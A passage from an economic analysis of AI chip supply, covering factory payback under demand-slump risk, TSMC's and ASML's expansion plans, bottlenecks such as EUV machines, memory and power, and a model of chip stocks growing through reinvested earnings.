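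If the owner has to build the factory first, it earns nothing during construction, and the boom may be over before it opens. The longest acceptable payback time, counted from the opening, is then

e^(−(r + d) × T) ÷ (r + d)

where r is the interest rate, d the yearly chance that the boom ends and T the number of years construction takes. (The formula treats both rates as continuous, so a rate of 30% means a 26% chance in the first twelve months.)

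If a factory takes three years to build, the boom has only a 41% chance of lasting until it opens, and a dollar earned three years from now is worth only 74 cents today. Multiplying these gives a factor of 0.30. A factory ready today would be worth 2.5 years of boom-time earnings, so one that opens in three years is worth 0.30 × 2.5 = 0.75 years, or nine months. To cover its cost, a $20 billion factory would have to earn $8 billion a year during the boom if it were ready today, but almost $27 billion a year if it opened in three years.

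The result depends on several assumptions. Each row changes only what it names:

| Assumption | Required payback |
|---|---|
| Three years to build, 10% interest, 30% chance of a slump | 9 months |
| Two years to build | 13 months |
| Owner spends the money evenly and stops if the boom ends | 16 months |
| Factory runs for ten years and earns a fifth as much in a slump | 18 months |
| 10% chance of a slump | 33 months |
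| No chance of a slump | 7.4 years |

The chance of a slump in chip demand matters most, and nobody can measure it. Shulman argues, in effect, that AI able to do any job would push that chance close to zero.

Dwarkesh Patel estimates that $6 billion of factories, apparently including those for memory, can equip a gigawatt of data centers every year. The parts for that gigawatt's 480,000 GB300s sell for about $5.3 billion. If two thirds of that is left after materials, wages and power, the factories pay for themselves in about 20 months. That is too slow for an owner who thinks the chance of a slump is 30% a year, but fast enough for one who thinks it is below about 16%. This rough calculation uses 2025 prices, and memory has since become much more expensive.

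### Who bears the risk

A chipmaker can accept a slower payback if someone else takes part of the possible loss. These figures start from the nine-month case:

| Arrangement | Required payback | Who takes on risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | Chipmaker only |
| Government pays 30% of the cost | 13 months | Taxpayers |
| Customer pays half the cost in advance and later takes chips of that value | 14 months | Customer |
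| Customer must buy five years of output at boom prices | 3 years | Customer |

The long contract helps most because it guarantees income during the years when a slump would hurt, but it is worth less if the slump might also bankrupt the customer. If the chance of that is 50%, the required payback period falls from three years to 23 months. A long contract with Microsoft is therefore worth more to a chipmaker than one with a company that is still losing money.

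A customer could also buy half of the factory. This helps if the customer is more confident than the chipmaker. A customer that puts the chance of a slump at 10% a year would accept a payback period of 33 months, and it may also expect to earn far more from using the chips than the factory earns from selling them. If both owners see the same risk, splitting the factory doesn't help, because the customer takes half of the income along with half of the cost.

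In the Fortune commentary *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*, Lichtenberg and Kumar (2026) argue that manufacturers expand cautiously because they could be left paying for new factories if demand crashes. They recommend sharing the cost and risk of those factories across the supply chain.

Chip designers have so far put much of their spare money into their own customers. These investments increase demand for chips but don't reduce the risk of building a factory. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked whether TSMC would also finance the companies that use its chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that it had not done so.

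### The case that buyers could afford far more factories

Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean argued in 2025 that the industry spends surprisingly little on factories. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, TSMC had invested $150 billion over five years. If its factories lose their value over five years, that costs $30 billion a year. Nvidia used about 20% of TSMC's capacity:

$30 billion × 20% = $6 billion

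Nvidia was on course to turn that $6 billion into $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Its profit for the year, about $100 billion, would have paid for everything TSMC had invested in the previous three years. Patel and Dean call this a "fab capex overhang" (a "fab" is a chip fabrication plant, and "capex" is capital expenditure).

TSMC later published numbers that support this arithmetic. It invested $167 billion in the five years to 2025, and AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Attributing 18% of the investment to AI chips again gives about $6 billion a year. If Nvidia's customers had paid 10% more for their chips, the extra $20 billion would have covered that cost three times over.

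But making the chips takes more than $6 billion. TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators was about $22 billion, which also had to cover research, materials, staff and profit, and memory makers need their own factories. AI chips also use some of TSMC's newest and most expensive equipment, so their share of its capital is probably larger than their share of its sales. The next factories will cost more too. TSMC says the equipment for a given number of wafers costs substantially more for its new 2-nanometre process, N2, than for N3.

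In August 2026, Dylan Patel agreed with Dwarkesh Patel that suppliers would expand, but said news of demand takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Earlier in 2026, Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, did not expect to have to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year by 2030. Zeiss has since accepted that target, which Dylan Patel considers too low.

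He also doubts that AI companies will pay for the expansion, because capital is scarce. He expects them to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, while the industry's capital spending reaches about $2 trillion. This objection is weak for the smallest suppliers, since by his own account $10 billion, or half a percent of that spending, would change Carl Zeiss's plans. The harder problem is that someone would have to make a similar deal with every company whose output limits total chip production.

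A Dwarkesh Podcast reader objected that the comparison can't show whether the factories TSMC already plans will be enough, and asked how anyone could tell whether Nvidia should put its money into TSMC or OpenAI. Nvidia also has reason to hesitate to pay for a factory, because the extra capacity could go to Google or AMD unless Nvidia reserves it.

The $6 billion figure therefore shows that buyers could afford many more factories, but not that any single buyer would gain by paying, or that a chipmaker would gain by building without such a payment.

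### Why TSMC held back

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that TSMC and ASML generally expand much more slowly than they could, because the investments are very risky. Hiring is part of the risk, since a company that trains thousands of people may have to lay them off a few years later. He expected the companies to stop being cautious once AI workers made the returns enormous and demand seemed assured.

Shulman also thought TSMC was underestimating AI. In July 2023, AI processors for servers brought in about 6% of TSMC's revenue. Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2* (2023) quotes Wei's forecast that they would grow by nearly 50% a year for five years and reach a share of revenue in the "low teens". Counterpoint Research (2023) gives 2027 as the year for that share. Shulman predicted a higher share.

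He was right within two years of the interview, as the share was already in the high teens in 2025. TSMC's AI revenue rose from a rate of about $3.8 billion a year in mid-2023 to about $22 billion in 2025, more than doubling each year. In January 2026 the company forecast that this revenue would grow at a rate in the mid-to-high fifties percent a year from 2024 to 2029. In July, Wei declined to give a number and said only that growth would be "stronger and stronger and stronger".

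TSMC had good reason to be careful in 2023. Shoppers were buying fewer electronics, and retailers were still selling stock left over from the pandemic, according to Fortune (2023). TSMC expected its sales to fall 10% that year. TrendForce's *TSMC 2023 Q2 Earnings Conference Full Transcript* (2023) shows the company tightening its capital spending towards the low end of its planned range of $32–36 billion. It spent about $30 billion that year and about the same in 2024.

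Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an article from early 2026, blames those two years for the later shortage. Cloud companies began to spend heavily after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while TSMC's investment fell slightly. A foundry is unusually exposed to a slump because buildings and machines make up most of its spending, and it can't cut those costs when orders stop. But TSMC's caution shifts the risk to the cloud companies, which lose sales when they can't get chips. Stratechery expects only competition from Samsung or Intel to push TSMC to take more risk.

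Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent months questioning the cloud companies that buy from his customers. They showed him how AI helped their businesses, and he checked their finances. TSMC also follows the progress of data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

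Wei could build too much if he relied on the sum of customers' forecasts. Suppose three AI companies each expect to win half of the market and order enough chips for it. Their orders would exceed what the market needs by 50%, even if each company reported its plans honestly. Wei said in July that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said that customers had asked for three, five or even ten new factories and that he could "hardly believe" the last number, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC founder says unnamed customers want 10 new fabs*.

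TSMC could probably survive a bad mistake. It is on course for about $176 billion of revenue and about $100 billion of operating profit in 2026, so seven months of profit would cover the year's investment. Even in the slump of 2023, its second-quarter operating profit was 42% of revenue. A collapse in AI orders would be much worse than that slump, because high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, now brings in two thirds of TSMC's revenue. Still, its profits suggest that it could take more risk but has had little reason to.

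### What happened to gas turbine makers

Companies that make gas turbines for power plants took the opposite risk in the early 2000s. GE, Siemens and others greatly expanded their factories because electricity demand seemed about to surge. Demand then collapsed, and Dwarkesh Patel and Dean write that the excess capacity almost bankrupted some of them.

The same industry now supplies data centres, and its factories normally need decades of orders to pay for themselves. Patel and Dean suggest that buyers could make a short boom worthwhile by paying much more. The three largest makers expect to sell 100 gigawatts of turbines for about $100 billion over five years, and together invest about $5 billion a year. If buyers paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation would rise from about 7% of a data centre's cost to about 14%.

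TSMC is in a stronger position than the turbine makers were, because it has much higher profit margins and can use some of its AI chip equipment to make phone chips. But Wei has said that he won't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it. TSMC therefore passes up some of the income that would make a risky factory pay back quickly.

### Spending plans for 2026 to 2028

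TSMC has raised its spending quickly since 2024, but hardly faster than its sales:

| Year | Capital spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | about $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion | about $176 billion | 34–36% |

Three years is too short a period to show that TSMC consistently invests about a third of its revenue. If it does, a chip shortage speeds up construction only as fast as it raises TSMC's sales. The company had $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, so a lack of money isn't what limits construction.

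TSMC started 2026 with a capital budget of $52–56 billion and raised it in July. Morningstar (2026) attributes the increase to larger 2027 budgets at the cloud companies. In October, TSMC kept the new budget and repeated that it would spend more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That is a modest promise, because TSMC spent $101 billion in those three years and analysts expect about $75 billion for 2027 alone. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

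TSMC may also spend less than it budgeted for 2026. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Market Business News). To reach even $60 billion, it would have to spend over $19 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the third.

TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five. These include plants for advanced packaging, and 13 of the planned factories are in Taiwan. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, but Wei gave no timetable and said that the pace would depend on the market. The company can therefore stop if demand weakens. In the worked example, having that option raised the acceptable payback period from nine months to 16.

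The new capacity will arrive in stages. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) gives these dates from the October call:

| Project | Start of production |
|---|---|
| N3 factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another N3 factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second factory in Japan, for N3 | 2028 |

TSMC also expects its yearly capacity for N2 chips to more than double in 2027, but most of its current spending will take longer to increase output. In January Wei said the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, because a factory takes two to three years to build. He was planning for demand in 2028 and 2029. In July he said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but could not rule out a dip before then. A factory that opens in 2029 might therefore have only a year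 or two of the strong demand he expects.

The rest of the supply chain is also expanding. An analyst on TSMC's call said ASML had announced in July that it would increase its capacity for EUV machines in 2028. Dylan Patel expects sales of chipmaking equipment, including sales to memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, to reach about $200 billion in 2027. Memory makers have plenty of profit to invest. Samsung forecast that its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 would be almost nine times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Wei cited a memory company's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 68%.

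### Competitors and factories for AI companies

TSMC now faces somewhat more competition. Apple has reportedly reached a preliminary agreement with Intel, and Nvidia is considering Intel for some of its 2028 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. In July Wei welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology because TSMC's packaging lines were full, which limited its customers' growth. By October he was saying he did not intend to "leave food on the table for others", according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

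This fits Stratechery's prediction that competition would make TSMC bolder, but stronger demand would have had the same effect. Intel also can't win customers quickly. Wei says designing a chip for a new process takes two to three years, and raising production takes another one or two.

Terafab is the closest thing to a chip factory financed by an AI company. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) describes it as a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX. SpaceX has stronger reasons to build than TSMC because it could use the chips itself and would lose sales in a shortage.

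TSMC confirmed in October that it was in talks with Terafab and had sent a team to assess sites in Texas. The companies had not chosen a site or agreed on how to work together, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory itself. Such a deal could combine Musk's money and willingness to take risks with TSMC's experience. The talks suggest that even a well-funded newcomer would struggle to make advanced chips alone.

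For now, chipmakers mostly invest their own earnings, and AI companies influence them through orders. But Epoch AI noted that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for production lines at SK Hynix. If customers do this on a large scale, profits from AI will start to pay for factories directly.

### Where the buyers' money comes from

AI chip orders depend on a few very large companies. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. TSMC's planned spending equals about 8% of that total, down from 10% in 2025, so investment in factories is growing more slowly than buyers' spending.

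According to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026), these four companies and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October. The figure covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. Much of it therefore doesn't guarantee chipmakers any orders in 2029. A cloud company can lease a building for 30 years and still delay buying new chips for it.

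The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their businesses bring in less cash than they spend on operations and investment. Both can borrow or draw on savings, but they now depend more on investors' willingness to lend. Lichtenberg and Kumar warn that borrowers often pledge their chips as security for loans. If some borrowers defaulted, lenders would sell those chips, which would lower the value of everyone else's. Cheap used chips would also compete with the output of new factories just as demand was falling.

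Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The PHLX index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187.

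TSMC can keep building factories even if its share price falls, because in 2025 its business generated NT$2.3 trillion in cash and it invested only NT$1.3 trillion. A fall in orders would hurt it more. Before the November sell-off, Zavier Wong of the trading company eToro told AFP that chipmakers would quickly be affected if funding costs led their biggest buyers to slow spending.

Falling share prices could also change what chipmakers expect. In the worked example, raising the yearly chance of a slump from 30% to 40% shortens the required payback period from nine months to a little over five. If the required return also rises from 10% to 15%, the factory has to pay for itself in about four months. TSMC last confirmed its budget on October 15, before most of the drop in share prices. It announced its 2026 budget in January, so it may announce its 2027 budget within weeks, which could show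 whether the drop has made it more cautious.

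## What limits how fast chip output can grow

Even with unlimited money, chipmakers could make few more AI chips in 2027 than already planned, because the most advanced factories are full and new ones take two to three years to build. By 2030, the main limit will probably be the number of EUV machines. Dylan Patel estimates that they could support about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, seven to ten times the 2026 level, if they made nothing else. The maximum could be much higher if the machines run faster than he assumes.

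### Short-run and long-run supply

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent. In the short run, chipmakers can only run their existing factories harder or switch them to other products. In the long run, they can build more. For chips, the short run lasts about two years, and longer if the makers of factory equipment have to expand first.

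Suppose chip prices double. If output rises 5% in the first year, the short-run elasticity of supply is about 0.07. If output has doubled after five years, the long-run elasticity is 1. Until then, the higher price mostly affects which buyers get the chips.

TSMC was making 160,000–175,000 wafers a month on its N3 process in the second quarter of 2026 and still could not fill its orders, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). It was planning to raise prices by up to 15%. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that TSMC would run its N3 lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year and move some production steps to other factories.

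The limits below are in roughly the order in which they hold back output:

| Limit | Level in 2026 | Time to add more | Plans | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 160,000–175,000 a month | 2–3 years | New factories from 2027 | Wafers from phones and computers |
| Memory | HBM uses about a quarter of memory wafers | About 2 years | New factories from late 2027 | Memory from phones and computers |
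| Advanced packaging | TSMC's lines full in July | Less than for a factory | Growth in step with wafers | Intel and packaging contractors |
| Factory buildings | About 20 TSMC projects under way | 2–3 years | Openings from 2027 to 2029 | Older factories |
| EUV machines | About 65 built | Several years | About 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 | Faster machines, older processes |
| Data centres | 20–30 gigawatts added | About 2 years per gigawatt site | About 10 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Factory-built sections |
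| Grid power | Connections delayed | Over 5 years in the US | Hundreds of gigawatts of gas generators on order | Power plants on site |

### Wafers from phones and computers

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026, Dylan Patel said that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers of the older N5 process and 170,000 memory wafers. At its mid-2026 rate, TSMC could therefore make enough N3 wafers for 35 to 38 gigawatts a year if it used them only for AI:

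| AI's share of N3 wafers | Gigawatts a year at the mid-2026 rate |
|---|---|
| 60% (estimate for 2026) | 21–23 |
| 86% (forecast for 2027) | 30–33 |
| 100% | 35–38 |

TSMC can make more AI chips without building new factories by using a larger share of its wafers for them. Once AI chips use all the wafers, their production can grow no faster than TSMC's total wafer output.

Phones are the largest remaining source of N3 wafers, accounting for about 437,000 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of these would make 700,000 Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. That is two gigawatts of chips by Dylan Patel's ratio. Some phone makers are already moving to TSMC's newer N2 process, which frees N3 wafers now but uses N2 capacity that AI chips will need later.

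### Memory

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. They started again only after prices had soared, so Dylan Patel expects no substantial new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in the October results interview *ASML Holding NV* (2026) that the company's customers, who include the memory makers, don't expect to catch up with demand before 2028.

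High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes the shortage worse because it needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. HBM4, the version in Rubin, needs nearly four times as much. Going by the figures in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, HBM accounts for about 9% of demand in bits but 22% to 28% of the wafers.

This also limits how much AI can gain from weaker sales of phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits when used for HBM, so the freed wafers could raise HBM output by only 20% to 27%. Makers also have less reason to switch than before, since ordinary memory has become about as profitable as HBM.

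Sales may not fall that far, either. Chiam and colleagues expected a drop of 10% to 15%. Dylan Patel, who runs the same firm, predicted that phone sales would fall from 1.1 billion to about 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027.

Chip designers could use ordinary memory instead of HBM, but it is so much slower that the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. HBM4 delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory occupying the same length of the chip's edge delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second.

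Slower service looks like a better substitute. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth if it ran the model at about half the speed on the chips it already has. He says customers don't want this because their most valuable work is urgent. More of them might accept it if chips became several times more expensive.

### Packaging and factory space

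Advanced packaging limited AI chip output a few years ago, but it is much simpler than making the chips, so companies can expand it faster. In March, Chiam and colleagues described packaging supply as tight but easing. TSMC saw no point in building more packaging lines than its wafers could fill, and customers could also use Intel or contractors such as Amkor and ASE. But TSMC's own lines were full in July, and the International Energy Agency still listed packaging among the shortages in November.

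The bigger problem for TSMC and the memory makers in 2026 and 2027 is a lack of space for new machines. Chips must be made in cleanrooms, buildings with almost no dust in the air, and chipmakers didn't start building enough of them in 2023 and 2024. Micron got around this by buying a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips. Dylan Patel thinks Elon Musk could build a cleanroom in a year or two, but that a newcomer would need much longer to learn to make advanced chips in it.

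### How many chips the EUV machines allow

An EUV machine prints one layer of a chip's pattern by shining light onto the wafer. An N3 wafer has about 70 printed layers, and about 20 of them need EUV. The 55,000 N3 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips therefore have to go through EUV machines 1.1 million times in total. Dylan Patel estimates that the N5 and memory wafers bring this to about 2 million passes. He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

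machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) ≈ 3.4

He rounds this up to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. He expected ASML to make about 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that output.

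Without the rounding, the ceiling is 207 gigawatts. Each row below changes one assumption, starting from 275 machines in early 2026:

| Assumption | Ceiling in 2030, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Dylan Patel's figures | 207 |
| Machines delivered during 2030 come too late to count | 177 |
| ASML makes 65, 85 and 110 machines in 2026–2028, then 110 a year | 223 |
| ASML's output keeps growing 30% a year after 2028 | 255 |
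| Machines average 100 wafers an hour | 276 |
| Every machine handles 230 wafers an hour | 635 |
| Other products keep half of the machine time | 103 |

The row that leaves out machines delivered in 2030 is more realistic than Patel's total, because ASML flies each machine to the customer in parts, then spends many months reassembling and testing it.

Dylan Patel puts current additions of AI capacity at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. That takes 70 to 100 machines, roughly a quarter to a third of those installed. Reaching 200 gigawatts therefore depends mostly on taking machine time from phones, computers and ordinary servers, which is a one-time gain. On his figures, the number of installed machines grows about 20% a year. From 2030, adding 100 machines a year to a fleet of 700 would expand it by only 14%.

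EUV machine time is also hard to shift between memory and processors, because the two need different equipment around the machine, and converting a factory from one to the other takes a long time.

Better chips get more computing out of each gigawatt, though they don't raise the ceiling on gigawatts. Dwarkesh Patel assumes chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year. If AI took every EUV machine by 2030, chip output would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5 a year until then, about as fast as now. If other products kept half of the machine time, the factor would be 1.9 to 2.1. Once AI had all the machines and could gain more only as new ones were built, growth would slow to a factor of about 1.6 a year.

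Older processes would help less. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chipmakers could return to 7-nanometre chips, which they can print without EUV. He guessed that the world has about as much 7-nanometre capacity as N3 capacity, perhaps 150,000 wafers a month, and that each wafer would provide half as much computing power as an N3 wafer. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, this capacity would add the equivalent of about 16 gigawatts a year, well short of the 50 to 100 he suggested. The memory for those chips would still need EUV.

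Dylan Patel thinks even half is too optimistic. He points out that Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper chips when each user gets 100 tokens a second. But Nvidia makes both on nearly the same process, so most of that gain comes from design. He accepts that a new design for the old process could recover some of the gain, though not the parts that depend on fitting more computing onto each chip.

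### What ASML says it can build

Under its latest plans, ASML would pass 100 standard EUV machines a year in 2028, about two years earlier than Dylan Patel forecast. In April 2026 the company planned to make at least 60 that year and at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, ASML (2026) expected to make about 65, planned to add 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. That means about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, all from its existing buildings, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

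In October, ASML said that even a 30 percent increase in capacity for 2028 would not meet demand. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML was looking for ways to make still more machines from 2028. ASML had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

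The biggest disagreement is about how fast the machines run. ASML rates its current machine at 230 wafers an hour, three times the 75 that Dylan Patel uses. A version rated at 260 will arrive in small numbers in 2027, and ASML expects to reach about 330 by 2031. Real speeds are lower than these ratings because difficult layers need more light than the ratings assume. Many installed machines are also older, and a new one in 2018 processed only 125 wafers an hour. Patel says he left out speed improvements for simplicity. His estimate of 200 gigawatts for a fleet of 700 machines is therefore probably too low, but 635 gigawatts is certainly too high.

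New machines will raise the average speed. ASML told investors that making 30% more machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity, because more of them will be the faster type. It also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own, which add capacity much sooner than new machines. High-NA EUV, a newer type of machine, may increase output further because it can print some patterns in one pass that now take several. Samsung plans to use it for mass production from 2028, and TSMC from around 2030.

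### Data centres, power and labour

A one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. Dylan Patel says that data centres take less than a year and that Amazon has built some in eight months, but he is probably describing single buildings. On either figure, a data centre usually takes less time to build than a chip factory.

Connecting to the grid can take longer than both. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that slow grid connections hold back growth, along with shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark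 and Finland far exceed what their grids can supply, and the agency expects some will never be built.

The agency's projection is hard to reconcile with Dylan Patel's. Three quarters of the extra 500 terawatt-hours equals a constant supply of 43 gigawatts. If AI data centres draw 60% of their full capacity on average, that is enough for about 71 gigawatts of data centres, or roughly three years of building at the 2026 rate. Either the agency has underestimated AI's growth, or many chips will go unused until more power is available.

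Dylan Patel thinks companies will find the power because they can generate it on site in many ways. Only three companies make the largest and most efficient gas turbines, but his firm tracks 16 suppliers of gas-powered equipment, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells, with hundreds of gigawatts on order. This equipment can cost $3,500 per kilowatt instead of the $1,500 for large turbines. A GB300 needs about 3.3 kilowatts, so this adds $6,600 per chip. Spread over 15 years at 8% interest, that is about 10 cents an hour, compared with a full cost of $3.50 an hour.

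The existing grid also has room outside peak hours. The Dwarkesh Podcast cites a Duke University study that found US data centres could use 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if they cut their demand for about 22 hours a year. Otherwise, a new connection takes over five years.

Labour could be harder to find than power. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts in a year would take 417,000 people, if each crew finished within the year. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. If every site kept its crew for 2.1 years, adding 100 gigawatts a year would take about 875,000 workers at any one time.

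Builders can reduce the work on site by doing more of it in factories. Dylan Patel expects suppliers, mostly in Asia, to ship complete rows of servers with the cooling, power and network cables already attached. Workers on site would then have far fewer pipes and cables to connect.

### Whether high prices stretch supply

Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean argue that experts underestimate how far suppliers can expand when buyers pay enough. Analysts named packaging as the bottleneck, then power, and each time companies found a way to keep growing. The 3.5 EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, and the gigawatt costs about $50 billion, so doubling the price of the machines would raise the final buyer's cost by just over 2%.

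ASML's record in 2026 is the best evidence for this view. Its output of EUV machines rose by more than 50% in a year, and between April and July it found capacity to make five more in each of 2026 and 2027. Shulman also said that makers of complicated products can manage growth of 50% followed by 30% a year.

But most of that growth fills orders placed at ordinary prices, and it still doesn't meet customers' demand. Higher prices also reach ASML slowly. It finished negotiating increases with its main customers in 2026 but expects the full effect only from 2028. ASML also buys about 80% of its parts by value from other companies, according to its *Our business strategy*. Each machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and Dylan Patel thinks Carl Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on them. Buyers can pay those specialists more, but training new ones takes years.

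So high prices have raised supply, but over years. Buyers who wanted more chips in 2026 mostly had to outbid someone else.

### What AI engineers could speed up

Shulman argues that AI would loosen these limits by relieving the shortage of skilled staff and working round the clock. He also told 80,000 Hours that the amount people build has always grown with the number of workers and machines available. Humanity grew from about 10 million people to 8 billion, and its production grew even more. He expects enough robots to speed up construction in the same way, first in places that allow it, as China and Dubai have done with new cities.

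There is some evidence that AI helps with the engineering. ASML says a neural network could cut one simulation of a part of the EUV light source from 24 hours to seconds, so its engineers could test many more designs. Thousands of its programmers use AI tools. But ASML says that diagnosing faults in EUV machines still relies heavily on human experts, and that engineers check the AI's answers against the laws of physics.

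AI workers' ability to work round the clock adds less in a chip factory than in an office, because chip factories already run day and night. If EUV machines already run 90% of the time, perfect maintenance could raise their output by at most 11%. AI could raise output more by finding ways to print each layer faster or waste fewer chips.

How much AI could shorten factory construction depends on how much of the time goes into thinking. Suppose a factory takes 24 months to build, and half of that time goes into design, planning and problem-solving. If AI did this work ten times as fast, the factory would take just over 13 months. Even if AI did it instantly, pouring concrete, installing machines and testing them would still take 12 months, unless robots sped up that work too. ASML's examples are all of faster design, software or repairs, and no chipmaker has yet shown that AI helped it finish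 a factory sooner.

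## What happens when AI workers' earnings buy more chips

If owners spend their chips' earnings on more chips, the stock of chips can grow without outside money. On Shulman's figures, it would double every 18 days even if owners reinvested only half their earnings. At late-2026 rents and costs, it would grow about 8% a year. In models of the whole economy, such a loop could raise world growth to 20% a year or more, but these models assume that AI can learn to do every job and that enough money will always buy more chips.

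### A one-line model

The stock of chips grows at the rate

growth = s × e ÷ c − w

where s is the share of earnings that owners reinvest, e is what a chip earns in a year after running costs, c is the full cost of a new chip, and w is the share of chips that wear out each year. Suppose owners reinvest half, a chip earns its own cost every year, and 20% of chips wear out:

0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, or 30% a year

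(This is the rate at any given moment. A steady 30% compounds to 35% over a full year.)

In Shulman's example, a chip costs $30,000 and earns $876,000 a year. With the same rates of reinvestment and wear, the stock of chips would grow at 1,440% a year. Starting from the world's current 33 million H100-equivalents, chips would outnumber people within five months.

Earnings per chip would fall long before then. If the elasticity of demand is 1.25, as the history of computing suggests, a tenfold increase in the number of chips would reduce earnings per chip to 16% of what they were, and a hundredfold increase would reduce them to 2.5%.

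New chips would also cost more if everyone tried to buy them at once. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, has a formula for this. The normal price is multiplied by

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here x is the computing power added in a year, as a fraction of the stock. The timescale a is two years by default, and χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. Each chip then costs 1.3 times the normal price if the stock grows by 10% in a year, 3.75 times if it grows by 50%, and ten times if it grows by 100%.

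The table shows yearly growth with half of earnings reinvested and 20% wear:

| What a chip earns | Chips at a fixed price | Price rises as in GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman's $876,000 a year | 1,440% | 95% |
| The same, after the stock has grown tenfold | 210% | 35% |
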